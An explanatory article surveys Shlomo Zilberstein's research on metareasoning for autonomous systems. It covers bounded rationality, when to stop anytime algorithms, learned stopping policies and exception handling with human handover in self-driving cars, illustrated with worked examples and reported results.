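# Shlomo Zilberstein on metareasoning: how autonomous systems can monitor their own reasoning and recover from failure

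## Why an agent with limited time should reason about its own reasoning

Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning. For example, a route-planning program is metareasoning when it decides how long to spend on the route, or which of two planners to run. Metareasoning matters most for robots, self-driving cars and other autonomous systems, because the world keeps changing while they compute. Shlomo Zilberstein, a professor of computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has worked on it since the early 1990s. According to his UMass Amherst faculty page, *Shlomo Zilberstein*, his Resource-Bounded Reasoning Lab studies what "rational" means for an agent that lacks the knowledge or computing power to find the best action.

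One of Zilberstein's examples is the four-way stop. Officially the first car to arrive goes first, but in practice drivers watch each other and settle the order by glancing, waving or revving their engines slightly. "There is a slight negotiation going on without talking," he said in *Programming safety into self-driving cars* (2015), a US National Science Foundation article published on Robohub. According to the article, autonomous cars in trials often got stuck at such stops because they could not read the other drivers' cues.

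The article links this paralysis to robots that compute for so long that they miss the chance to act, and mentions an experiment by the roboticist Alan Winfield. In his own account, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) gives a different cause. His robot simulated what it and others were about to do, and used the simulation to head off a second robot, a stand-in for a person, that was rolling toward a virtual hole. It succeeded every time with one robot to save, but with two it saved one of them in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14. It had time to save one in those 14 runs too, but it started toward one robot, detected the other, and turned. A faster processor would probably not have helped. It also wouldn't help a car that can't interpret a wave, though someone on the pavement couldn't tell that car from one that is still computing.

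### Bounded rationality and the two levels

In classical decision theory, a rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Choosing that action takes computing time. For this reason, Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. They mention a chess program that would pick the right move but might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

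Bounded rationality is the more modest standard of acting as well as possible given limited time, computing power and knowledge. The economist Herbert Simon proposed studying it, and in 1971 the statistician I. J. Good described a version in which the agent maximizes expected utility after accounting for the time and computing used in deliberation. In a 1997 tutorial, *Resource-Bounded Reasoning*, Zilberstein argued for this accounting because the computing needed for an optimal decision often lowers the overall value of the result. He also observed that the best amount of deliberation varies from situation to situation. Metareasoning is useful because of this variation. If ten seconds were always best, a designer could write that limit into the program. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) note in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* that designers still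 usually choose a fixed planning time from experience.

An agent that sets its own planning time has two levels. The object level solves the task, for instance by searching for a route, and the meta level monitors and controls the object level. Michael Cox and Anita Raja, in their manifesto *Metareasoning* (2008), add a ground level beneath both, where the agent moves and perceives. They say the meta level spends some effort deciding what reasoning to do and how much, and they warn that this can interfere with what happens at the ground level.

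The meta level can control more than how long an agent plans. Budd and colleagues describe a robot that crosses a radioactive site and absorbs a dose while it stands and plans. A good meta level makes the robot pause and plan in the safer areas, so that it can drive through the hazardous ones without stopping. The meta level can also change the planner's settings or switch to a different planner. A chess program could look ahead along billions of lines, so the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks, "What is worth thinking about?" His answer, in *Defining Intelligence* (2017), is to do the computations that should improve the final decision fastest.

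### Anytime algorithms and the cost of time

The meta level can do little if the object level produces nothing until it finishes. Much of Zilberstein's work therefore uses anytime algorithms, which can be interrupted at any moment and tend to give better answers the longer they run. A planner for delivery rounds might start with any tour that visits every address and then keep reordering the stops to shorten it. If it is stopped early, it still has a usable tour, but a longer one. Researchers have built anytime algorithms for tasks including motion planning, object detection and probabilistic inference.

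To decide when to stop an anytime algorithm, the meta level needs to estimate how much the solution would improve with more time. Traditionally, the estimate comes from a performance profile, a model of how the algorithm's solution quality grows with time. The profile is built in advance by running the algorithm to completion on many sample problems, often more than a thousand, and recording the quality along the way. A larger system may contain several anytime algorithms, say one for vision and one for planning, that have to share the available time. In *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, Zilberstein (1996) surveyed the control problems this raises.

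The meta level also needs a measure of what a solution is worth once the clock has run. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, use a time-dependent utility function, U(q,t), the worth of a solution of quality q that arrives at time t. It often splits into two parts:

U(q,t) = U_I(q) − U_C(t)

U_I(q) is the intrinsic value of the solution, ignoring the wait. U_C(t) is the value lost to the time spent. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1 and a perfect route is worth 100 points. The table below shows how an invented planner's routes improve with time. Its last two columns give U when each second subtracts 10 points, as it might with traffic building up behind the car, and when each second subtracts 2, as in a parking lot.

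| Seconds | Quality q | Value U_I(q) | U at 10 points a second | U at 2 points a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 60 | 50 | 58 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 80 | 60 | 76 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 88 | 58 | 82 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 91 | 51 | 83 |

In traffic, the car should stop planning after two seconds. In the parking lot, a fourth second of planning still improves the plan by slightly more than the delay takes away. The planner and the problem are the same in both cases, and only the harm from delay differs. This example gives the whole quality column in advance, but in a real run the agent has seen only the rows so far and must predict the others, so stopping rules take some work to design.

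Splitting the formula in two assumes that a second of delay lowers utility by the same amount whether the plan is good or bad. This is often reasonable, but it fails for a hard deadline. Once Winfield's stand-in has rolled into the hole, a brilliant rescue plan and a mediocre one are equally useless. Subtracting the same time penalty from every plan cannot express that, but the more general U(q,t) can.

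### Models of the task: MDPs and POMDPs

In Zilberstein's work, the task on which quality is measured is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At a four-way stop, the states might record which cars are waiting and who arrived first, and the actions might be to wait, edge forward or go. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. The rewards might be slightly negative for every second of waiting and strongly negative for a collision. Solving the MDP yields a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state.

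In an MDP, the agent knows the current state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, covers cases where part of the state is hidden, such as when a car at a junction cannot see what another driver intends to do. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it after each observation. Suppose the car starts with a probability of 0.7 that the other driver means to yield. A driver who means to yield stays still for the next second with probability 0.9, and one who means to go stays still with probability 0.3. If the other car does stay still, the probability that its driver means to yield rises to (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3), or 0.875. Some actions are worth taking partly for the information they provide, such as edging forward to see whether the other driver reacts.

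The meta level can have its own MDP. In Budd and colleagues' version, each state combines the situation in the world with the planner's internal condition, and the meta level chooses either to plan a little longer or to carry out the next step of the current plan.

### Zilberstein's case for metareasoning, and the alternatives

An agent can cope with limited computing power without metareasoning, so the extra level needs a justification. Zilberstein gave one in a 2008 paper, "Metareasoning and Bounded Rationality", and contributed a chapter of the same title to the book that Cox and Raja (2011) edited. He sorted the computational approaches to bounded rationality into three classes, only one of which relies significantly on a metareasoning component. He argued that this class has desirable properties and noted that it includes many of the effective methods researchers had developed since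 the early 1980s. That record shows that the approach can work, but not whether simpler designs would have done as well. His older observation that the right amount of thought can differ from case to case is a stronger argument, because some part of the system then has to assess each case.

The simplest alternative is what Simon called satisficing, which means searching until a solution reaches a preset "aspiration level" and then stopping. It needs no performance profile or estimate of how much delay matters, and it adds almost no computation. In the table above, a rule that stops at the first solution of quality 0.85 or better stops after three seconds in both settings. It scores 58 in traffic, where the best possible is 60, and 82 in the parking lot, where the best in the table is 83. A gain of one or two points may not justify building a meta level. But on a harder problem, where quality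 rises slowly to 0.80 and stays there, the satisficing car keeps searching while the delay lowers its score, unless someone has added a time limit. Choosing that limit well raises the original question of when to stop.

Bounded optimality is the more ambitious alternative. A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, and for a given class of environments one of them, or a small group, does better than the rest. Russell and Subramanian propose that designers look for that program. They object to metareasoning as an ideal because metalevel computations also take time, and the metalevel problem is often harder than the object-level one. An agent that tried to find the perfect amount of thought before every decision could spend longer on that than on the decision. Russell goes further and denies that "rational action" makes sense for a bounded system. In his view, one can ask only which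 configuration would do best on average over the decisions the system will face.

This objection is still strong against exact metareasoning. Three decades later, Budd and colleagues report that no generally applicable exact algorithm exists, and the metalevel MDP described above is larger than the MDP of the task itself. They conclude that metareasoning must take less effort than it saves. The objection is much weaker against a fast approximation, such as a rule that takes a fraction of a millisecond to decide whether a planner should run for another tenth of a second. With bounded optimality, the difficulty is finding the best program. Russell and Subramanian did this for a simple class of machine architectures, which they illustrated with an automated mail sorter, a far simpler case than a car in city traffic.

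The two camps also overlap. Russell and Subramanian cite early work by Russell and Zilberstein as a step toward making bounded optimality precise, and Russell uses metareasoning to control game search. A bounded-optimal program may well contain a small meta level, if one is useful on that machine and in that environment. The remaining dispute, over whether an approximate monitor gains more utility than it uses up, is largely empirical.

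### Controlling thought and doubting the model

So far the meta level has only decided how long to think, where, and with which planner. These decisions assume that the object level's model of the world is correct. The q in U(q,t) is normally quality measured against that model, so a route can score 0.95 and still be useless because the map doesn't show that a road is closed. Running the planner longer will only refine the useless route.

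Noticing that the model no longer fits the world is a separate use of metareasoning. The agent watches for a mismatch between the model's predictions and the sensor readings, and the right response may be to switch to another model, ask for help or stop the car. In a 2022 article listed on his UMass Amherst lab's *Research* page, Sandhya Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Ece Kamar call incomplete models inevitable in complex real-world settings, whether people write the models by hand or machines learn them. For vehicles, his group uses a set of exception handlers, separate decision processes that each resolve one kind of unmodeled situation. Most research on metareasoning for planning has focused on the other use. Budd and colleagues assume an accurate model, as they say most earlier work did, and they call metareasoning under model uncertainty "largely an open problem". The one recent formulation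 they cite handles only small bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown payoffs.

The two uses can conflict on a real street. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. The four-way stop, which had paralyzed test cars a decade earlier, was no longer the obstacle in itself. But the cars sometimes requested a confirmation before moving, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo does not describe its system in terms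 of metareasoning, but the trade-off is the same. Checking an unusual situation before acting was sensible and had worked in smaller outages, but in this one the check took too long. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about the outage so that they could cross more decisively.

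## Deciding when to stop an anytime algorithm

The quality of a plan often rises in jumps. A route planner may shorten a route a little at a time, stall, and then find a much shorter route around the other side of a building. The table below shows an invented run with such a stall. Its utility function is U = 100q − e<sup>0.3t</sup>, so the penalty for time grows by more with each extra step of planning.

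| Step t | Quality q | Cost of time | Utility U | Gain from one more step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 58.7 | +9.5 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.8 | 68.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 67.5 | +9.1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.3 | 76.7 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 4.5 | 76.5 | |

A myopic stopping rule compares the current utility only with the utility after the next step. At t = 2, another step would lower the utility slightly, so the rule stops the algorithm with a utility of 68.2. A nonmyopic rule compares the current utility with the best utility at any later step, so it lets the algorithm run through the stall and stops it at t = 4 with 76.7, the highest value in the table.

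Both rules depend on future solution quality. Zilberstein and his colleagues have estimated it from earlier runs on other problems and from the current run. They have also trained agents to decide when to stop without predicting quality.

### Computing a stopping policy in advance

In 2001, Eric Hansen and Zilberstein published a method that relies on earlier runs. Their performance profile gives the probability Pr(q′ | q, t) that a solution of quality q at time t will have quality q′ one step later. Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003), in *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, a conference tutorial, present the rule that turns this profile into stopping decisions:

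V(q,t) = max { U(q,t), Σ<sub>q′</sub> Pr(q′ | q,t) · V(q′, t+Δt) }

V(q,t) is the value of holding a solution of quality q at time t and deciding well from then on. The first term inside the brackets is the value of stopping now, and the second is the expected value of running for another step of length Δt. The agent stops when the first term is at least as large as the second. Dynamic programming solves the equation backwards, starting from the last time step, where stopping is the only option.

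Suppose that the run in the table has to end at t = 4. In earlier runs, a quality of 0.70 at t = 2 was always still 0.70 at t = 3, and then rose to 0.80 at t = 4 with probability 0.3. At t = 3, the agent should continue, because stopping is worth 67.5 and continuing is worth 0.3 × 76.7 + 0.7 × 66.7, or 69.7. Continuing is therefore also worth 69.7 at t = 2, which is more than the 68.2 from stopping. The agent should continue at t = 2 even though quality will not rise at the next step and will probably not rise at the one after. This holds for any probability of a rise above about 0.15.

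Checking the quality of a solution can take time, so Hansen and Zilberstein also considered policies that account for a fixed cost per check and set how long the program runs before the next one. Greenwald and Zilberstein show such a policy for a program that improves delivery-style tours over eleven time steps, with tour quality divided into levels from 0 to 5. The program runs for five steps before the first check. If the tour is at level 5, the program stops. At level 3 or 4 it runs for one more step before another check, at level 2 for three steps, and at level 1 for four. At level 0 it runs for all six remaining steps unchecked, presumably because a check would be unlikely to change the decision.

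At run time the agent only has to look up the answer in a table, which takes almost no computation, because most of the work is done earlier. Hansen and Zilberstein generated and solved a thousand random problems to build a profile for tours of just twelve cities. Greenwald and Zilberstein considered this too much simulation, and added that no theory explained how to generalize from one set of problems to another. The policy is also optimal only if the profile is exact.

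### Fitting a curve to the current run

In 2018, Svegliato and colleagues stopped using the profile. Their monitor records the quality of the current solution about every tenth of a second. At each check, it fits a curve to all the qualities recorded so far on the current problem and extends the curve to predict later ones. The curve has the form θ<sub>1</sub>g(x + θ<sub>2</sub>) + θ<sub>3</sub>, where x is time, g is a function whose growth slows, such as the arctangent or the logarithm, and the three θ values are chosen to give the best fit. The method can be implemented in a few lines of Python.

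If p<sub>t</sub> is the projected quality at time t, the myopic rule computes the projected gain from one more step:

MPVC = U(p<sub>t+Δt</sub>, t+Δt) − U(q,t)

The nonmyopic rule uses the best projected utility at any later time t′:

NPVC = max<sub>t′</sub> U(p<sub>t′</sub>, t′) − U(q,t)

The planner keeps running as long as the chosen quantity is positive. If it correctly projects the run in the table, MPVC at t = 2 is −0.6 and NPVC is +8.5, so the planner stops there under the MPVC rule and continues under the NPVC rule.

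A real projection will not be correct. Two points cannot determine a curve with three parameters, so suppose that the agent makes its first projection at t = 3, after seeing 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70. The best-fitting arctangent still rises despite the stall and projects a quality of about 0.73 at t = 4. The agent therefore continues, though the projected gain is under 2 points and the real one is 9. After the jump to 0.80, the best fit is almost a straight line and projects 0.85 at t = 5, so the agent plans past the best stopping point. The agent was lucky to continue at t = 3 and wrong to continue at t = 4, though the extra step loses only 0.2 points in this run.

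A smooth curve can predict that improvement is tapering off and roughly where it will level out, but not a jump that nothing in the run so far suggests. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) write in *Stop! Planner Time* that such jumps are common and that quality curves from real algorithms and problems rarely show smoothly diminishing returns. A profile built from earlier runs has an advantage because it can include the probability of a jump.

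Even so, curve fitting did better than the offline method in the 2018 tests. Svegliato and colleagues used 50 travelling-salesman problems at each size from 50 to 90 cities. In these problems, a planner looks for the shortest tour of the cities. The nonmyopic curve-fitting rule lost an average of 1.1% to 1.6% of the achievable utility, compared with 1.8% to 3.7% for Hansen and Zilberstein's offline nonmyopic method. Curve fitting also achieved higher utility on job-shop problems (scheduling tasks on machines) and quadratic assignment problems (placing facilities to keep the flows between them short).

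A few lines of curve fitting could beat a provably optimal policy because the proof assumes an exact profile. A real profile averages over many problems and may describe none of them well. It also sorts quality and time into a few bins, and it becomes less accurate when the processor is busier than it was during the earlier runs. Curve fitting raised utility on the travelling-salesman problems by only 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points. Its bigger practical benefit was probably saving preparation time, since building a profile and policy for these problems could take hours.

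Whether a rule looked one step ahead or further mattered much more. The myopic curve-fitting rule lost 14% to 37% on the same problems, and the myopic offline rule lost 34% to 57%. If returns diminish smoothly and the penalty for time grows ever faster, a myopic rule with accurate predictions stops at the right point, because a step that isn't worth its time will never be followed by one that is. The large losses suggest that this condition often failed, either in the tours or in the curves fitted to them.

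### A robot that trades time for collision risk

Svegliato and colleagues also tested the rules on a path planner for a small wheeled robot. The planner gradually lowers the probability of hitting an obstacle, and that probability is the only measure of quality. In simulations on an office map and two maps of coal mines, average utilities were 87 to 88 for the nonmyopic curve-fitting rule, 85 to 87 for the myopic curve-fitting rule, and 56 to 79 for the nonmyopic offline method. The myopic rule looks only one step ahead, but it did nearly as well as the nonmyopic rule because this planner's returns diminish smoothly.

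The researchers then ran the nonmyopic rule on the physical robot, in a room where boxes stood between it and the goal. They kept the start and goal the same and changed only the cost of time. When the cost was low, the robot planned for longer and avoided the boxes entirely. When it was high, the robot stopped planning early and took a dangerous path between them. The stopping rule worked as designed in both cases, even though the second path was unsafe. The test covered four settings of the cost of time, from zero to infinite, so it shows that the method runs on real hardware but doesn't provide a collision rate.

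### Learning when to stop

Curve fitting starts from scratch on every problem, so a delivery robot that plans a thousand similar routes gets no better at deciding when to stop planning. In *Adaptive Metareasoning for Bounded Rational Agents*, a 2018 workshop paper, Svegliato and Zilberstein proposed using reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by rewards. They tested the idea on one common benchmark. In the 2020 paper *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms*, Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein developed it into a general technique that works with several learning methods, tested it on more problems and added an optimality theorem.

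They treat the stopping decision as an MDP. A state is a pair (q,t), the quality of the current solution and the time spent on it, and the actions are STOP and CONTINUE. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, which depend on how the planner behaves. The reward for CONTINUE is the resulting change in utility, U(q′,t′) − U(q,t), and the reward for STOP is zero. The rewards in a run therefore add up to the final utility minus the starting utility. Since the starting utility is fixed, maximizing total reward also maximizes the final utility.

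One of the learning methods they use, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction η of the way toward what it has just observed:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next state. If every run looked like the one in the table, the agent would first learn that CONTINUE is worth about 9.1 at t = 3. That value would then feed back into the estimate for t = 2, which would approach −0.6 + 9.1, or 8.5. The nonmyopic rule computes the same gain from a perfect projection, but this agent never projects a quality curve. To reach t = 3, it must sometimes continue when stopping looks better, so it starts with a random policy and picks a random action 10% of the time at first, then less often as training goes on. For safety-critical uses, the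 paper suggests designing a more sensible starting policy from the utility function.

According to the theorem, the optimal policy of this MDP stops the planner optimally if the change in quality is Markovian, meaning that once the agent knows the current quality q and time t, the earlier history of the run doesn't help predict what comes next. Suppose that one planner's quality has just risen from 0.60 to 0.70 at t = 3, and another's has been stuck at 0.70 since t = 1. If the stuck planner is less likely to improve, the condition fails, because both planners are in the state (0.70, 3). The policy must still treat them alike. Curve fitting can distinguish them because it uses the whole history. Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that quality and time may not be enough and suggest adding features of the planner, the problem or the computer to the state. The theorem also applies to the optimal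 policy, which a learner may not have found by the end of its training.

In the experiments, each learner trained on 5,000 random problems. The offline method used a profile built from 2,000 problems, all solved to completion. Some learners used a table with a separate estimate for every combination of quality and time. Others used a Fourier basis, which represents the estimates as a weighted sum of smooth waves, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar ones. The results below are ranges of average utility loss, in percent, across problem sizes or maps.

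| Task | Offline method | Tabular learners | Fourier-basis learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, 40–90 cities | 9.0–15.3 | 8.6–26.4 | 2.3–6.8 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 2.5–5.5 | 14.4–18.3 | 1.4–2.8 |
| Quadratic assignment | 4.3–7.1 | 3.4–4.4 | 0.4–1.2 |
| Robot path planning, simulated | 10.6–12.0 | 3.6–6.7 | 2.3–3.4 |

The Fourier-basis learners did better than the offline method on every problem. The tabular learners beat the offline method on the assignment and robot problems, but did worse on all the job-shop problems and nearly all the travelling-salesman ones. With 5,000 training problems, reinforcement learning therefore needed a way to generalize between similar states to beat the offline method consistently.

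Svegliato and colleagues did not compare the learners with the 2018 curve-fitting rule, so their experiments don't show which is better. Losses were 1.1% to 1.6% for curve fitting in the first paper and 2.3% to 6.8% for the Fourier-basis learners in the second, but these figures don't settle the question. The offline method's losses on travelling-salesman problems also rose between the papers, from 1.8–3.7% to 9.0–15.3%, so something other than the stopping rule must have changed, perhaps the cost of time or the way the researchers built the profile.

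The choice between curve fitting and learning probably depends on how often the agent will face the same kind of problem. Curve fitting needs no training, so it suits a planner that meets a new kind of problem every day. A learner needs thousands of examples but can keep adjusting. When the number of cities changed, the Fourier-basis learners adapted within 1,000 problems, whereas the offline method needed a new profile and policy.

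None of these methods handles uncertainty about how harmful a delay will be. The 2018 and 2020 papers both assume, as Hansen and Zilberstein did, that only the planner's performance is uncertain. A car that pulls over to plan may be unable to predict whether traffic will build up behind it. If it guessed wrong, it would stop planning at the wrong time even with a perfect model of the planner's performance.

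### Changing the planner's settings and planning while acting

In *Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning* (2022), Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues trained a neural network to monitor a planner and choose at each step whether to stop it and, if not, how to change its settings. One of their planners was anytime weighted A*, which searches for a route by ranking partial routes on g + w·h, where g is the cost so far, h is an estimate of the remaining cost, and w is an adjustable weight. The planner usually finds a route quickly when the weight is high, and tends to find a better one, but later, when it is low.

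Bhatia and colleagues write that quality and time alone will likely not satisfy the Markov condition, so their network also receives features such as the current weight, statistics on the partial routes still under consideration, and the processor load. On about 900 of 1,000 sliding-tile puzzles, it matched or beat the best conventional method. A version that could change the weight but not stop early matched or beat that method on about 850. The conventional methods all ran to the one-second deadline, so the results show that stopping and tuning work well together, but not that the network stops better than the earlier rules.

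They applied the same network design to RRT*, a motion planner that grows a tree of possible movements from randomly sampled points. The network learned to direct the sampling toward the edge of the tree until the planner found a first path. After 1,000 samples, the average path quality was 0.73, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 for two versions with fixed settings. Delay before the deadline was not penalized in this test, so all of the improvement came from tuning.

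All the methods so far assume that the agent can measure the quality of its current solution. This is easy for a tour, because the agent can add up the distances, but it can take a lot of computation for a policy in an MDP, because the agent has to work out the average result of following it. In their 2024 paper, Budd and colleagues trained a network to decide when to stop without using the solution's quality as an input. The network uses information about the planner's progress and the problem's difficulty, and learns from the cost of the policies the agent carries out.

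They tested it on 1,000 new problems in each of two simulated tasks, a race track and a search for undersea treasure. In the treasure task, quality can jump suddenly when the planner discovers a better treasure. In both tasks, the network achieved a significantly lower combined cost of planning and acting than two alternatives that estimated the quality at each step. One used a quick but inaccurate estimate and often stopped too soon. The other evaluated the policy properly, but this increased the computation needed for planning by 50% to 100%, and the agent learned to stop very early to avoid the extra computation. This illustrates the old objection that metareasoning can use more computation than it saves.

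The agent in the 2024 paper plans once and then acts. In Budd and colleagues' 2026 paper, the robot at the radioactive site can stop planning with part of the plan unfinished and return to that part later.

Deciding when to stop is also a problem for language models that reason at length before answering, which became common in 2025 and 2026. Longer reasoning can improve the answer but takes more time and computation, and the quality of an unfinished answer is usually as hard to measure as the quality of an MDP policy.

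## Recovering when a vehicle meets something its model left out

A perfect stopping rule doesn't help when the planner's model leaves out something on the road, such as a delivery van parked across the lane. Zilberstein's group worked on this problem with researchers from Nissan. Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein (2017), in *Online Decision-Making for Scalable Autonomous Systems*, had already divided driving into many small decision processes. Their car starts new processes as it meets other road users, each process recommends an action, and a fixed priority order reduces these to a single action. They tested this in six simulated scenarios and on a prototype car.

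*Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, 2019) describes an introspective autonomous system that has a normal process for the task itself and a set of exception handlers. A meta level decides which one has control at any given time. Earlier fault diagnosis methods could detect and identify a problem, but they offered no general way to resolve it without human help.

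### How control passes between the processes

The meta level is a POMDP, and the exception is the hidden part of its state. If the belief indicates normal operation, the meta level runs the normal process for a fixed period. If it indicates an exception, the meta level suspends the normal process and runs the matching handler until it finishes. Each process then returns a signal, such as success, failure or a blocking obstacle, which the meta level uses to update its belief and choose the next process.

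When its belief is too uncertain to support a choice, the car can wait or edge forward to learn more, or hand control to a person. A human-assistance handler also covers any exception without its own handler.

Four of the paper's five authors also filed a patent application in 2018, *Introspective Autonomous Vehicle Operational Management* (Svegliato, Witwicki and colleagues, 2020). It traces a run in which the first attempt at recovery fails. The normal process drives for five periods, which might last a second each, and reports nothing unusual. After the sixth it reports an exception. The meta level suspends it and starts a handler, which tries one or more maneuvers and then returns a failure signal. The meta level then goes back to the normal process, because that might resolve the problem or make it easier to choose the next handler. When the exception recurs, the meta level hands control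 to a person in the car or at a remote station.

In this run, the meta level keeps its belief fixed while a handler is driving, and it may set no time limit on the handler. If it has chosen the wrong handler, the mistake can therefore go uncorrected until that handler stops. The 2019 paper recommends that every handler keep checking whether the conditions that triggered it still hold, and stop if they don't. The safety of the design thus depends on the handlers' self-monitoring as well as on the meta level.

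### The four profiles

A handler may be an MDP with its own states and actions, or a procedure written by a human expert. The meta level works from four profiles that summarize what happens when a process runs, and uses none of these internal details. The examples below describe an invented handler for parked cars, which starts after the vehicle has waited briefly behind one.

| Profile | What it gives | Example |
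|---|---|---|
| Transition profile, τ | Probability of each ordinary state afterwards | No wait 0.8, long wait 0.2 |
| Exception profile, ξ | Probability of each exception afterwards | No obstacle 0.8, parked car 0.2 |
| Cost profile, ζ | Expected cost of running the process | 12 seconds |
| Indicator profile, ι | Probability of each signal, given the state at the end | Failure signal 0.95 if the parked car still blocks the road |

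Let s be the ordinary state, which in the driving example is how long the car has been waiting, and let e be the exception. If process p starts in (s,e), the probability that it ends in (s′,e′) is

Pr(s′,e′ | s,e,p) = τ<sub>p</sub>(s′ | s,e) · ξ<sub>p</sub>(e′ | s,e)

The reward for running p is −ζ<sub>p</sub>(s,e). After receiving signal i, the meta level computes its new belief as

b′(s′,e′) ∝ ι<sub>p</sub>(i | s′,e′) · Σ<sub>s,e</sub> Pr(s′,e′ | s,e,p) · b(s,e)

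and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The sum predicts where the process has led, and the indicator profile corrects the prediction in light of the signal.

Multiplying τ by ξ assumes that the final wait and the remaining exception are independent, given the starting state, which can be wrong. Suppose that the invented handler either passes the parked car immediately or waits a long time and fails. A long wait with the road still blocked then has a probability of 0.2, but the product gives 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. A meta level planning with these profiles would greatly underestimate how often attempts are long and fail. A single joint profile would fix this, though designers would have to estimate more probabilities. The paper does not explain how its authors estimated their probabilities.

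### Parked cars, garbage trucks and pedestrians

In the driving example, the normal process is a route planner. Its states are intersections, its actions are road segments, and the cost of each segment is its length. It assumes there are no obstacles. The exceptions are three kinds of obstacle: static ones such as a parked car, dynamic ones such as a garbage truck that repeatedly stops and starts, and erratic ones such as an unpredictable pedestrian.

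All three handlers use the same small model, which tracks the car's position relative to the obstacle, whether the left and right lanes are open, and whether the obstacle is still blocking the way. The car can stop, edge forward, go, pass, or pass with caution, and every step carries a penalty of 1 until the car is clear of the obstacle. The handlers differ only in the probability that the obstacle will start or stop blocking the way. This probability is low for a static obstacle, so the best policy is to pass immediately. It is higher for a dynamic obstacle, so the car passes with caution, and highest for an erratic one, so the car waits for it to move.

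Mistaking the type of obstacle could therefore be dangerous. A pedestrian who pauses in the road may briefly look as still as a parked car, but the static handler would pass at once, while the erratic handler would wait. The table below uses invented probabilities to show how the car's belief might change if it detects a blocking obstacle that isn't moving and gets the same reading a second later.

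| Exception | Belief before | Chance of this reading | Belief after one reading | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Static | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Dynamic | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Erratic | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Suppose that the static handler costs 12 for a static obstacle, 40 for a dynamic one and 500 for an erratic one, because passing a pedestrian immediately is dangerous. Human help costs 30 in every case. After one reading, the expected cost of the static handler is over 40, mostly because of the 5% chance of a pedestrian, so calling a person is better. After the second reading, one second later, the expected cost falls to about 25, so the vehicle can use the static handler and avoid a handover. The full POMDP policy also takes later decisions into account, including what to do if the handler fails, but it weights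 costs by their probabilities in the same way.

### Why not use one large model?

A single model of the route and all the obstacles would make the switching unnecessary, but it would be enormous. Each handler has 5 positions × 2 left-lane values × 2 right-lane values × 2 blocking values, or 40 states. For a route with 30 intersections and three kinds of obstacle, the combined model has

30 × 40<sup>3</sup> = 1,920,000 states.

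The meta level has 16 states, one for each combination of four wait times and four exception values (none, static, dynamic and erratic). The route planner has 30 states and each of the three handlers has 40, so the separate models have 166 states in total. A fourth kind of obstacle would raise that total to 210, but it would raise the combined model to 76.8 million states.

Svegliato and colleagues conclude that even state-of-the-art solvers could not solve the combined POMDP, citing a solver from 2003. This is too strong as a general claim. By 2010, the sampling planner in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* performed well on problems with about 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>56</sup> states. It samples possible futures from the current belief, so it never has to list every state. *DESPOT* (Ye, 2016) describes another sampling planner, which researchers built into a self-driving system for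 real-time control. These planners give approximate answers and have to compute while the car is driving, but a million states does not rule them out.

The count of 1.92 million also assumes that the combined model tracks a parked car, a garbage truck and a pedestrian all at once. The 2019 system cannot do that because its exception variable has only one value at a time, and the 2019 paper leaves interacting exceptions to future work. A combined model with the same restriction would need only 30 × (1 + 3 × 40), or 3,630 states. That is still much larger than the separate models, but the gap is no longer exponential.

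Separate models also let a designer add a handler for fallen trees without rebuilding the one for garbage trucks. The meta level needs only a new exception value and the new handler's profiles, though its policy has to be recomputed.

### What the driving test measured

The researchers simulated a route with 12 obstacles: three static, three dynamic, three erratic and three that only the human-assistance handler could deal with. They added the handlers one by one. In the table below, an incident is an obstacle that stops the car from finishing the route, either by causing a collision or by making the car wait forever.

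| Handlers available | Incidents | Time driven autonomously | Handovers | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
| Human help only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750.2 s |
| Human help, static | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700.0 s |
| Human help, static, dynamic | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 649.8 s |
| Human help and all three | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 599.5 s |

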